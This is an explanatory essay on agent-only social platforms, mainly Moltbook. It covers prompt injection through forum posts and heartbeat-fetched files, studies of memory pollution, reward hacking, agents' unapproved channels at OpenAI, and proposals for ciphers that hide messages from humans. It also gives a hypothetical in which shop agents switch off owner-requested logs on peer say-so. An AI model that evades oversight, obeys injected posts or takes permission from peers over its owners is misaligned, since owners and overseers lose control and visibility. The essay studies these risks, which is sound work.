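# Social platforms for AI agents only: cooperation, collusion and peer review

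## What agent-only platforms are and what is hoped and feared from them

An agent-only platform is an online space where only AI agents write. They post, reply to one another and often vote on posts, while people at most look on. The best-known example is Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened in January 2026. Similar sites followed within weeks, some for general discussion and others for scientific research. That year, agents under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also improvised channels that nobody there had approved. Supporters expect such spaces to let agents pool what they learn and correct one another's mistakes. Critics expect agents to pick up aims and errors there that their operators never notice.

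### How a post changes what an agent does

An *agent* is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps towards a goal. At each step, the program gives the model a text called the *context*, which contains instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. The model writes its next step, such as a request to open a web page. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the context for the next step. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act or answer, and people who supervise agents often rely on it. An agent's *owner* is the person or organisation that runs it and on whose behalf it should act.

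When an agent opens a forum, the posts enter the same context as its owner's request and can affect its next step just as the request does. This is often useful. In Moltbook's first days, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, pointed to a post in which an agent explained how it had gained remote control of its owner's Android phone and linked to a setup guide. Another agent that reads the post can follow the guide without being retrained, because the post is now part of its input.

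Attackers can use the same route. *Prompt injection* is text that someone places where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For instance, a post might end with an instruction for any agent reading it to send its owner's passwords to a certain address. Developers train models to refuse such instructions. In January 2026, Willison judged that the newest models were better at this than earlier ones but still very far from guaranteed safety.

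Two further parts, memory and the *heartbeat*, make the influence last. OpenClaw, the open-source program that runs most of the agents on Moltbook, stores memory as plain text files on the owner's computer and loads the long-term file at the start of each session. A sentence that an agent copies from a forum into that file on Monday is in its context again on Friday. The heartbeat is a timer that wakes an agent at intervals so that it acts without a request. The default interval is 30 minutes in most set-ups, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation. Moltbook's joining instructions use this timer to have the agent fetch a file from the site every four hours or more and follow what is in it. As Willison pointed out, owners have to hope that nobody with bad intentions ever controls that file.

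A forum can mislead an agent without an attack of that kind. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, built a closed replica of Moltbook and let OpenClaw agents browse it on their heartbeats. The researchers planted ordinary-looking false claims about software security, financial decisions and academic references, without any hidden instructions, and then gave the agents related tasks as an owner would. Within the same session, the claims misled agents at rates up to 61%, and the strongest factor was apparent agreement among other posters. In routine note-taking, agents saved false claims to long-term memory at rates up to 91%, and the claims still influenced behaviour in later sessions at rates up to 76%. Some of the effect remained when the researchers mixed the false posts with harmless ones.

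Those are maximum figures, and they come from the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. OpenClaw's developers have since added a filter that keeps text from untrusted sources out of the automatic process that moves notes into long-term memory. Part of the problem remains, because OpenClaw still encourages agents to write down lasting facts as they work. Heartbeats also still run by default in the same session as the owner's conversation, the design that Zhang and colleagues blamed.

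Agents can also pass on methods, including ways to cheat. Developers train and test agents on tasks in which an automatic program, the *scorer*, decides whether the agent has passed. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. For example, an agent that has to repair a program until it passes ten checks might delete the checks. If one agent shares such a method on a board, all the others can use it without having to discover it themselves.

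### Three kinds of platform

Public forums built for agents copy websites that people already use. Moltbook resembles Reddit in that it sorts posts into topic communities and votes help determine which posts an agent sees first. By February 2026, Zhang and colleagues had listed agent counterparts of many other services, including MoltOverflow for technical questions, Clawdslist for small ads and Shellmates for dating. One directory, Moltiverse, listed more than 50 active sites. Owners send their agents to these sites on purpose, even if few owners keep track of what the agents read there.

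Research forums are for scientific work. On the more developed ones, such as Agent4Science and ClawInstitute, agents post hypotheses, methods and results, and criticise each other's work in reviews. A simpler example is beach.science, where users connect agents that generate and share hypotheses and can then pay for real-world experiments.

Agents create improvised channels themselves. Any place where one agent can write and another can read will work, such as a shared folder or code comments. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used a public wiki as a message board (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Associated Press). These channels have no written rules or appointed moderators, and the people responsible for the agents may not know the channels exist.

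All three have small forerunners. For *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues built a simulated town in which 25 agents, each with its own character and memory, started conversations, spread news and arranged group activities, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Chirper.ai, a social network on which only chatbots posted, opened in 2023. In 2024 the pseudonymous researcher janus ran Act I, a project in which chatbots talked with people and with each other. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* places Act I in the same lineage.

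### The hope

William Bolton and Ben Williams, research fellows in AI for science, argue in *AI Scientists Need a Social Network* (2026) that an agent working alone repeats mistakes other agents have already made, or stops and waits for a person. Their main example is negative results. Human scientists leave most of these unpublished, because journals favour positive results and writing up a failure takes time and brings no credit. Other groups then run into the same dead ends. An agent's inputs, logs and reasoning are already digital, so sharing them takes little effort. Bolton and Williams compare this sharing to bacteria passing genes to their neighbours, because a tactic that one agent finds could spread quickly to all the rest.

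The case for agent-only platforms includes division of labour as well as shared memory. An agent that needs to understand an unfamiliar area could ask one that already works there. Marek Kowalkiewicz, a professor of digital economy at QUT Business School in Australia, extends this to agents with different owners. He imagines agents responding to a surprise tariff by looking for other parts suppliers and checking their sustainability credentials. He sees Moltbook as a first sign of agents representing different parties and getting results together.

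The remaining part is error correction. Before making an important decision, an agent could ask others to look for faults. This helps more if the reviewers miss different errors. Suppose each reviewer misses one error in ten. If their misses are independent, two reviewers will both miss one error in a hundred, and three will all miss one in a thousand. If all three run on the same model and miss exactly the same errors, the rate stays at one in ten. Mistakes that several models make on the same cases are called *correlated errors*, and they are the main reason to doubt that adding reviewers always improves review.

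Bolton and Williams admit several risks: floods of worthless posts, a narrowing of research towards the same few topics, and dangerous information reaching people who would misuse it. They want filters or controlled access for dangerous information, and they think that rewards for exploration and for work on neglected subjects can prevent groupthink. They worry less about worthless posts, because GitHub, where programmers share code, is full of useless projects and remains useful. This comparison seems too optimistic, because a programmer can skip a bad project without harm, while an agent that reads a bad post has already taken it into its context. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, false posts still had an effect after being diluted among harmless ones.

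### The fear

David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and founder of a non-profit that warns of AI risks, made the opposing case in *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity* (2026), published in the Guardian in March. He notes that the agents can send messages, handle documents and complete purchases. He argues that new ideas and trends keep arising wherever agents meet, so developers cannot reproduce in advance the social setting an agent will work in. An agent can therefore pass every test in isolation and still behave dangerously among others. Krueger adds that researchers have documented AI systems disabling shutdown mechanisms and trying to copy themselves, and he fears that sites like Moltbook could become a breeding ground for agents that nobody controls.

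Part of his evidence is weak. He cites a Moltbook post that called for a "total purge" of humanity. He grants that it was probably somebody's joke but puts weight on its upvotes, which he says presumably came from other AIs, though this is a guess. His argument about testing does not depend on that guess and is much harder to answer.

A group of agents could go wrong in several ways. An agent can adopt a goal from its peers, because a post such as "we are all working on this now" enters its context alongside the owner's request. False beliefs can spread further as more agents repeat them. If nine agents repeat one agent's mistake, a newcomer sees ten agents who seem to confirm it, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues, apparent agreement misled the agents most. Habits can also become hard to change. A *convention* is a shared way of doing things, such as a common format for reporting results,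 that members follow because the others do. It becomes a *norm* when members enforce it by criticising or correcting those who break it. The same pressure could preserve a format that no human can read.

*Collusion* is cooperation between agents to gain an advantage in a way their owners or developers did not intend. Two agents that approve every paper they review for each other would be colluding, even if neither had explicitly proposed a deal.

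The larger a network of agents is, the harder it is for people to notice what the agents are doing. In *The First AI Social Network Is a Warning Shot*, Alex Kantrowitz (2026) thought that the agents on Moltbook were mostly playing roles. He worried more about later networks, where a poisoned prompt or a stolen credential could spread from agent to agent too fast for people to follow. People can also see the effects of agents' messages without discovering the channel that carries them. According to the historian Rutger Bregman (2026), OpenAI staff repaired software that had crashed under agents' messages without realising that the agents were using it as a message board. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that a swarm of agents able to take over the internet might be only six to twelve months away.

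Some researchers find this way of talking misleading. The computer scientist Vishal Misra told Ortutay that OpenAI's agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the company had secured its test environments badly. He may well be right about the cause. But agents pursuing a goal set by humans can still use means their owners would have forbidden, and can settle on those means together, so the fear does not depend on agents having formed an agenda of their own.

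### Effective and insular at once

The hope and the fear both depend on agents paying attention to one another's posts, which is how they can help or mislead each other. One possible result is *productive coordination*, in which agents together achieve something their owners want that they would not have achieved separately. Another is an *insular group*, a set of agents that take goals, beliefs or permission from one another instead of from their owners, without effective human supervision.

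One group can fit both descriptions. Imagine twelve small online shops, each with an agent that keeps its website running, and a board that the twelve agents share. A fault stops card payments at every shop. One agent finds a repair and posts it, and within an hour all twelve shops are selling again, where each agent alone would have needed a day. But the repair works only if the agent switches off the log of failed payments, which the owners had asked their agents to keep. One agent asks on the board whether this is allowed. The others reply that they have all done it, so it does the same, and no owner hears of the exchange. Judged by sales alone, the group looks like a complete success, but the permission came from other agents, and the owners lost a record in which they might have noticed the next fault.

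Four questions therefore need separate answers in any case where agents write to one another:

1. Does the interaction change what the agents do? A long thread proves little, because each agent might have written the same thing without reading the others. Good evidence compares the same agents with and without the posts.
2. Does the group achieve more than its members would alone? A fair test gives an equal number of agents the same time and computing power and keeps them apart.
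3. Whom does the result serve? It may be the owners, but it may also be the platform's operator or an outsider who planted a post. In a case of reward hacking it may be nobody, with only the agents' scores to show for it.
4. Can humans see what is happening and stop it? On a public forum anyone can read a suspicious post, yet only the agent's owner or the site's operator can do much about it. With an improvised channel, the people who could switch the agents off may not know that there is anything to read.

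## Moltbook: how the site works and who was really posting

Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. He says he wrote none of the code himself and instead described what he wanted to an AI assistant, which built the site. According to the front page, humans were only "welcome to observe". Within three days, agents seemed to have founded a religion, published manifestos against humanity and begun planning a language that no human could read. People were behind a good deal of this, though how much is still disputed.

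### Joining, posting and earning karma

An owner first installs an agent program, usually OpenClaw, and connects it to a language model such as Claude or GPT. The owner can write whatever they like in SOUL.md, a text file that sets out the agent's character. To sign the agent up for Moltbook, the owner sends it one message with a link to a file on the site and a request to follow its instructions. OpenClaw users call such a file a *skill*, meaning written instructions, sometimes with small programs attached, for a task the agent has not done before.

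The agent does almost everything else. Willison listed the steps in the file. The agent saves a copy of the instructions, then registers an account through the site's *API*, an interface that lets one program send commands to another. It receives a secret key that works like a password and a claim link to pass on to its owner. The owner posts a message on X to prove that the agent is theirs. After that, the heartbeat prompts the agent to return to the site every few hours.

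On each visit the agent can read, post, comment and vote in topic groups called *submolts*. DW's examples include m/blesstheirhearts, where agents complain affectionately about their owners, and m/todayilearned, where they share practical tips such as a guide to controlling an Android phone. Upvotes add to an agent's *karma*, a public score, and a leaderboard shows which agents have the most.

The joining file also suggests subjects, such as something the agent helped "your human" with that day, which makes it harder to tell what the agents came up with themselves. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study of the site's first fourteen days by Ning Li of Tsinghua University in Beijing, reported that 17.2% of posts before the first shutdown used the "my human" way of talking about owners. The phrase was in the instructions that every agent had loaded, though it looks like slang the agents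 developed among themselves.

All posting goes through the API, and the web pages only display the results. The site receives a command and a valid key, neither of which shows whether a model or a person wrote the text.

### From launch to Meta's purchase

The site grew fast. On 30 January, Willison saw front-page counters showing 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts. A day later, agents were posting nearly 43,000 times a day, by Li's count. A cryptocurrency token called MOLT, launched alongside the site, rose by more than 1,800% in 24 hours.

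Well-known people in technology also reacted quickly, and some of them changed their minds. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the site "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. *Takeoff* is the point at which AI begins to improve faster than people can follow. Platformer reported that the screenshots he was quoting were fake. He later called Moltbook "a dumpster fire" and warned people not to run the software on their computers. Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity". Willison, who had first called it the most interesting place on the internet, told the New York Times a few days later that most of it was "complete slop" and that the agents were playing out science fiction from their training data, according to the interview quotes on his own site. He still took the site as evidence that agents had become much more capable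 in the previous few months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought that Moltbook might be a passing fad but that OpenClaw was not.

On 31 January the news site 404 Media reported that a security hole let anyone take over any agent on the site. Moltbook went offline and came back about 44 hours later, on 3 February, and every agent needed a new key. Later that month Schlicht's team added a puzzle meant to keep humans from posting. On 10 March Meta bought the site for an undisclosed sum and moved its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Shortly before the purchase, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had said that he did not find Moltbook "particularly interesting", although it amused him that humans were sneaking in.

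The site was still running in late 2026. On 6 June, its front page listed 2,895,874 registered agents, 206,839 of them (about 7%) as human-verified. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026; latest version 7 October) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, far fewer than the number registered.

### The open database

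The security hole also produced the best evidence on who owned the agents. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found it within minutes of browsing the site as ordinary visitors. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the code that every visitor's browser downloads contained a key to the site's database. Such a key is normally harmless because rules on each database table limit what its holder can read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave access to the whole database.

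The exposed database contained 1.5 million agent credentials, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. A few of those conversations included passwords to other services, including keys to OpenAI accounts. An outsider could use an agent's credential to post as that agent, and could rewrite existing posts without any credential, which Wiz confirmed by editing one. Wiz first contacted Schlicht at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last fix was in place at 01:00 the next day. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently.

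Until that night, anyone who found the key could have altered any post. The posts that made Moltbook famous date from those first four days, so they are less reliable as evidence.

The table of owners listed about 17,000 people for 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 agents each. That average is probably a misleading guide to the typical owner. Nothing limited how fast an owner could register agents, so one person with a short program could create a million of them, while thousands of others brought a single assistant. The sceptical newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 objected to the homepage figure of 1.5 million for this reason. Wiz concluded that the site "was largely humans operating fleets of bots".

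Vote counts were also unreliable. Wiz published the record of an agent called KingMolt, which had 502,223 karma but only 18 followers. An agent named Shellraiser proclaimed itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, far more than the number of active agents. A Shellraiser cryptocurrency soon followed. The upvotes on the "total purge" post that worried Krueger may not have come from agents either.

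### People posting as agents

People could pose as agents without using the security hole. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, got in by copying the commands from the joining instructions and sending them by hand. Somebody also registered an account as Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, and posted a tender message about Musk. The account passed the ownership check because the real Grok account on X had confirmed it. The person responsible later admitted to tricking Grok. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026) that asking the chatbot to repeat the confirmation would have been enough.

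The purpose was often advertising. The Verge linked several prominent accounts to people with something to promote. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, traced some of the most widely shared screenshots to marketers and found that others showed posts that had never existed on the site. He told Fortune (2026) that there was also a middle category of posts, written by an AI on a topic chosen by a human.

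Other people flooded the site. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments that Li collected, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests one script working through a list. In *When Agents Talk*, the security firm 10a Labs (2026) identified two spam campaigns that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute.

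Many websites keep programs out with a *CAPTCHA*, a test that people pass easily and programs do not. Moltbook uses a reverse version meant to keep people out. Anyone submitting a post has a short time to solve a lobster-themed arithmetic problem written in scrambled text. A language model can read such text immediately, but a person needs longer.

A person can pass the puzzle by giving it to a language model, and a short program can automate this. 10a Labs found that people could also solve it by hand. Even a perfect puzzle would show only that a model was available when the post was submitted, so an owner could still pass by dictating a post word for word to an agent that complies.

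The puzzle can also wrongly reject an AI. One of the best-known accounts, eudaemon_0, wrote 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days, according to *Autoreflection* (2026). Nearly half its comments came less than five seconds after the previous one. No person types that fast, yet Moltbook briefly suspended the account for failing the test meant to show it was an AI. *Autoreflection* gives a plausible explanation, which is that eudaemon_0 had described a security set-up that would prevent an agent from answering a challenge embedded in the site's content. Ignoring instructions from strangers helps protect an agent from prompt injection, but it can also make the agent ignore Moltbook's puzzle.

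### Can anyone tell a prompted post from an unprompted one?

An observer probably cannot tell from a single post whether the agent wrote it on its own or a human directed it. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) sets out the argument formally. The observer sees only the post's public features, such as its text, time and community. For any post that an agent wrote on its own, some private instruction ("write about this topic, in this style, around this time") would have produced a post with exactly the same features. Since the observer cannot see whether a human gave such an instruction, the features cannot settle the question.

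This still allows claims about large groups of agents, if some visible behavior tends to accompany human direction. Li used the timing of posts, because an agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while owners prompt their agents whenever they like. Li measured this regularity with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3.

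Li could classify 9,838 accounts with at least five posts each. Of these, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li calls autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li calls human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% fell in between.

The 54.8% figure is the share of accounts with irregular timing, and many of their posts may have had no human prompt. For example, an agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of its visits would score about 0.7, outside the autonomous group, although nobody prompted it. An agent that posts every half hour, but only during the eight hours a day its owner's laptop is open, would score about 2.6, well within the range Li attributes to humans.

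It is just as easy to mistake human-directed posts for autonomous ones. A person's script that posts an advertisement every hour has perfectly regular timing, and so does an agent whose owner once wrote "preach this religion" into SOUL.md and then left it alone. "Autonomous" here can only mean that nobody seems to have triggered the individual post.

Li checks the method mainly against the shutdown. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But every agent needed its owner to set up the new key, so the order of return mostly shows which owners were paying attention. The paper is also inconsistent about who returned first. Li says in one passage that irregular accounts did, but in another explains a high share of regular accounts after the restart by saying that heartbeat agents needed no manual set-up and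 resumed before their owners did. Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin to test the method on. I trust the study's conclusion that human prompting was common, but not its exact percentages.

### Where the alarming posts came from

The religion, Crustafarianism, began on 29 January with a post announcing that "The Church of Molt is open" and that 63 seats for prophets remained. The founding agent's owner says it all happened while he slept. Li found irregular timing on the account behind the first post and took the post's absurd humour and exact numbers as further signs of a human author. The style is weak evidence, since language models write absurd humour with exact numbers when asked. Alexander also doubted the owner's story, and pointed out that an agent can keep working on one religion for days if its standing prompt tells it to. With such a prompt, the owner could have caused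 the posts while asleep.

The hostile manifestos are harder to trace. The first appeared early on 30 January, from an account whose score of 0.88 falls in the ambiguous middle. Li's evidence for human authors is that such posts fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% after it, the steepest drop of any theme in the study. People may have been keeping the theme going and lost interest when they had to reconnect their agents. The drop could also have occurred because the theme went out of fashion or because a few prolific agents never came back.

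One owner claimed that his agent had turned hostile by itself. The account, named after Sam Altman, posted messages all over the site to trick other agents into switching themselves off. The owner said he had only asked it to save the environment. Alexander did not believe him, partly because the campaign needed far more initiative than any other OpenClaw agent had shown.

The calls for privacy have the clearest commercial explanation. The agent eudaemon_0 campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, out of sight of "humans watching the feed", and its owner had built an app for that purpose. Alexander read the campaign as a sign of too much loyalty to a human, possibly with some direct human control, and found this reassuring. It is less reassuring for oversight, because a successful commercial app hides messages from people just as effectively as one that agents build to rebel.

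### Proposals for new languages

Some Moltbook posts went further and proposed that agents stop writing in human languages. Stine Lyngsø Beltoft and colleagues analysed more than 500 of these posts in *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), which they presented in October at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

The proposals had two main purposes. One was to save *tokens*, the fragments of words that models read and write and that most providers charge for. A shorthand that halves a message's length roughly halves its cost, which an owner might well welcome. The other purpose was to evade oversight by writing posts that humans would not understand. A prominent example is Symbiotica, a cipher introduced by Wib&Wob, an account that presents itself as an AI with two personas.

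A shorthand that agents adopt to save money can become as unreadable as one they adopt to hide what they say, without anyone breaking a rule, so the motive matters less to a supervisor. An agent can propose a language in one reply, but the language becomes a convention only if a second agent answers in it and others keep using it.

Li's figures count posts that discuss secret languages, not posts written in one, so they don't show whether agents used such languages. These posts fell from 0.75% of the total before the shutdown to 0.48% after, the smallest drop among the themes Li tracked. Li could not classify the account that started the theme and called its origin mixed. Of all the alarming themes, this one has the least evidence of human staging.

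### Early self-organisation or "AI theater"

Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review was sceptical of Moltbook, calling it "peak AI theater". In *On Moltbook*, Schneier (2026) calls the magazine's article good and quotes its finding of "more puppetry than autonomy" even in posts that bots had written. People create the accounts, verify them and write the prompts. Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that builds agents for businesses, told the magazine that "nothing happens without explicit human direction".

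Taken literally, Greyling's claim is false, because agents on a heartbeat post without being asked, and nobody approved eudaemon_0's comments one by one. The sceptics' better argument is that owners' prompts shape what the agents write. Alexander searched X for people who had revealed their prompts and found only four cases, most of them some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". A model trained on countless forum threads and science-fiction novels will follow such an instruction by inventing a religion or a robot uprising. *Welcome to Moltbook*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the agents' writing as imitative and performative, and includes a report from someone who had a copy of Claude join in and found that its comments were much like all the others.

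Alexander offers the most useful test for the other reading. He asks whether the posts have real causes and effects outside the site, leaving aside whether agents mean what they write. One could check, for example, whether an agent that complains about a cryptocurrency project is actually working on one, or whether members of a religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath stop using them at work that day.

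A few cases pass, at least in part. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes an agent whose job was to remind its owner of Islamic prayer times. It began to comment on other agents' problems from an Islamic perspective, so its work had shaped what it wrote. Then eudaemon_0 took up that agent's distinction between *ikhlas* (sincerity) and *riya* (doing good for show) and repeated it for days. Alexander suspects that a messaging app had placed the idea permanently in eudaemon_0's context. In another case, an agent offered others a dollar in cryptocurrency to review its owner's product, and at least one seems to have done the review and collected the money.

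Other cases are not credible when checked. One agent thanked another for a new way of working, saying it "used to spend weeks" debating software designs, but no agent of its kind had existed for more than a few weeks. An agent's own report that a post changed its behaviour is therefore poor evidence that it did.

Alexander's verdict after the first weekend was "not too real yet". Most projects had no members besides the agent that started them. He blamed the limits of the models, which could then manage tasks that take a person about four hours. An agent could found a religion within that limit but not run one. He expected the limit to lift, and agents can now handle considerably longer tasks, so the failures of February 2026 are weak evidence of what agents on such a site could do today.

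10a Labs argues that the agents are closer to directed personas than to independent actors, because their owners write the files that determine what they believe and how they behave. But once thousands of agents read and answer one another, the firm argues, an instruction can spread further than the person who wrote it intended or could control. The firm's manual checks confirmed that some posts tried to steal credentials or get agents to run harmful commands. The risk to an agent that obeys such a post is the same whether a human or another agent wrote it.

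## Moltbook measured: do the agents influence one another?

Almost everything on Moltbook is public, and by October 2026 several research teams had downloaded and measured it. They agree that agents comment often but rarely converse, and disagree on whether the agents influence one another. One team found that agents keep writing about the same subjects regardless of what they comment on or how others vote. Another reported that agents respond to upvotes, adopt local customs and object when others break them. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams counted different things, and some of the reported effects could appear even if no agent had read another's posts.

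### Many replies, few conversations

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the site's first three and a half days, in which 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Of the posts, 94.6% drew a comment, and half of the first comments arrived within 24 seconds. But 93.5% of comments got no reply from other agents, and about a third of all messages were exact duplicates.

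Holtz also measured *reciprocity*, the share of reply links between agents that have a matching link back. An agent has one link to each agent it has replied to. If it has replied to ten others and two of them have at some point replied to it, two of its ten links have a match. Reciprocity across the whole site was about 20%, compared with 30–70% in the human networks that Holtz cites.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower reciprocity, 3.3%, over a longer period. It covered 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the 40 days to 9 March. In 91.4% of the threads that had comments, the post's author never commented. In 85.6%, every comment replied to the original post rather than to another comment. A language model trained on human debates classified 64.6% of comments as neither supporting, disputing nor rephrasing the post above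 them.

Longer threads have a little more structure. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia followed the site for eight months, until 6 October. Among discussions with at least 25 comments, 13.2% were completely flat. This is compatible with the 85.6% above, because most threads are short and a thread with a single comment can only be flat. Even in these larger discussions, the longest chain of replies was typically three comments deep. Busier threads had more direct replies to the post, but their reply chains were hardly any longer.

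These figures do not show whether agents influence each other, since an agent can follow a repair guide without writing to its author. Testing for influence requires comparing the same agents before and after contact.

### Does an agent write differently after contact?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, made that comparison using 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments, from the site's launch to 8 February. (Neither Li is the Ning Li who timed agents' posts.) They define *socialisation* as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained contact with other agents, beyond any drift that would have happened anyway.

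Their main tool is the *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The average of the lists for an agent's texts is a position that represents what the agent usually writes about. If other agents influence that agent, its position should move.

The first test compared the earlier and later halves of each agent's posts, for every agent with at least ten posts. Most agents' posts changed only a little, and in different directions. They were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it, whereas a newcomer picking up the community's interests would move towards it. The most active agents changed least, which is unsurprising because an average of fifty posts is steadier than an average of five.

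Li and colleagues also tested whether an agent's posts change after it comments on another agent's post. If an agent that usually writes about gardening comments on a post about encryption and is influenced by it, its next posts should be closer to encryption than its earlier ones. They compared about twenty posts before each comment with about twenty after it. On average, the later posts were no closer to the post the agent had commented on. The result was much the same when they substituted a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

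The researchers tested the effect of votes in a similar way. They took the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring posts from each run of ten by one agent, then checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer to the high-scoring ones. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the scores among the posts and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results were nearly the same for both subject matter and wording.

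The site as a whole did not settle on a common vocabulary either. New words and phrases appeared and old ones dropped out at a steady rate. The average subject of a day's posts hardly changed after the first days, though individual posts still differed widely. Agents that never read each other's posts and wrote only from fixed instructions could produce the same stability.

To look for lasting leaders, the researchers ranked agents each day by *PageRank*, which gives an agent a high score when other high-scoring agents reply to it. A few agents stood out on any given day, but the group kept changing. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential members or notable posts. Thirty got no comments. Only one drew recommendations of accounts or posts that existed, and those recommendations did not agree with each other. The lack of comments is weak evidence that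 the agents have no consensus, because they may not have seen the questions. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts by accounts without karma mostly go unnoticed.

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents interact without influence, but their data support only the narrower claim that contact rarely changes the subjects an agent posts about. If an agent that writes about Islamic prayer reads a warning about a malicious skill and deletes that skill from its owner's computer, the forum has affected its behavior, but its later posts may look the same as its earlier ones. The commenting test also mostly describes very busy accounts, because an agent needs about forty posts to fill both sides of the comparison, and the average author in the data wrote between seven and eight.

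Shorter-term effects do appear. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,335 agents from 27 January to 28 February and used a language model to label posts and comments as hostile if they attacked another agent. Under hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Part of this gap may exist because some subjects provoke quarrels whoever raises them, but we would also expect a gap if the post in an agent's context shapes its reply.

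Both results can be true, because an agent brings into a new session only what it has saved in its memory files. A quarrel it hasn't written down can affect its next comment without affecting its posts the next day.

### Upvotes and popularity

Feng and colleagues also report that agents respond strongly to rewards, which seems to contradict the shuffled-score test. For each of about 45,000 agents, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. They take a share above half as a sign that success made the agent post more. The share was around 60% among the agents with the highest karma and fell to around 35% by the middle of the karma ranking.

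Chance could produce much of this pattern. If an agent has written *n* posts and each is equally likely to be the most popular, the expected share of posts that come after the most popular one is (*n* − 1)/2*n*, which is below half because the popular post itself counts towards the total. This is 33% for an agent with three posts and 45% for one with ten. Agents that post more therefore score higher even if they don't react to anything, and they also have more chances to collect karma. Chance alone never takes the expected share above 50%, so the 60% needs another explanation. Encouragement might explain it, but an agent's most popular post will also tend to come early, with many posts after it, if the site gets most of its attention in its first days.

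The team also compared posts with the agents' descriptions of themselves. After their most popular post, 71% of the 9,214 agents in this test wrote posts that matched their descriptions less well than before. But the match was poor from the start and was weakening anyway during agents' first week on the site. Only 5.8% of posts matched their author's description better than 95% of random pairings did, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The shuffled test by Li and colleagues is better evidence on whether votes change what agents write about. That test did not measure how often agents post, so votes could still have a modest effect on activity.

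Popularity on Moltbook is very uneven, as it is on human sites. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that comments per post roughly follow a *power law*, in which the number of posts with at least a given number of comments shrinks by the same factor each time that threshold grows tenfold. Their exponent of 2.22 means that of every 1,000 posts with at least 100 comments, about 60 have at least 1,000 and about four have at least 10,000. Over the full eight months, a curve with somewhat fewer giant threads fits better.

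The three researchers connect this to earlier experiments in which agents followed majorities. The site's ranking could have the same effect. A post with a few votes moves up the page, so more agents see it and some comment, even if each agent judges the post independently. Holtz notes more generally that statistical patterns like these also arise in networks with little social interaction.

The agents do differ from humans in one way, which is how upvotes grow with comments. On Reddit, upvotes grow roughly in proportion to comments. On Moltbook, they grow as the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, so a thread with ten times the comments has only about 6.2 times the upvotes.

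Nobody has explained this pattern. Downvotes are only 0.31% of all votes, too few to matter. The author's standing, how contentious the subject is and the age of the thread do not account for it either. A general reluctance to vote would lower the number of upvotes equally for discussions of every size, so it would not explain the pattern. The pattern does show that a long discussion on Moltbook is a poor sign of approval.

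### Customs, complaints and warnings

A custom that agents keep up among themselves would be a stronger sign of influence than a popular post. Feng and colleagues sorted the posts of 189 submolts into groups of similar texts and asked a language model whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear pattern. In 130 of the submolts (69%), at least one group followed one.

This method can detect that posts are similar, but not why. In a community for introductions, agents that run on the same few models will introduce themselves in much the same way without copying one another. The most common pattern on the site was a command for *mbc-20*, a scheme in which accounts create, or "mint", cryptocurrency tokens by posting a fixed line of code. These commands made up 57% of posts in the data, with 356,389 on 9 February alone. Because the scheme sets the format, these posts are not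 evidence that agents arrived at a convention.

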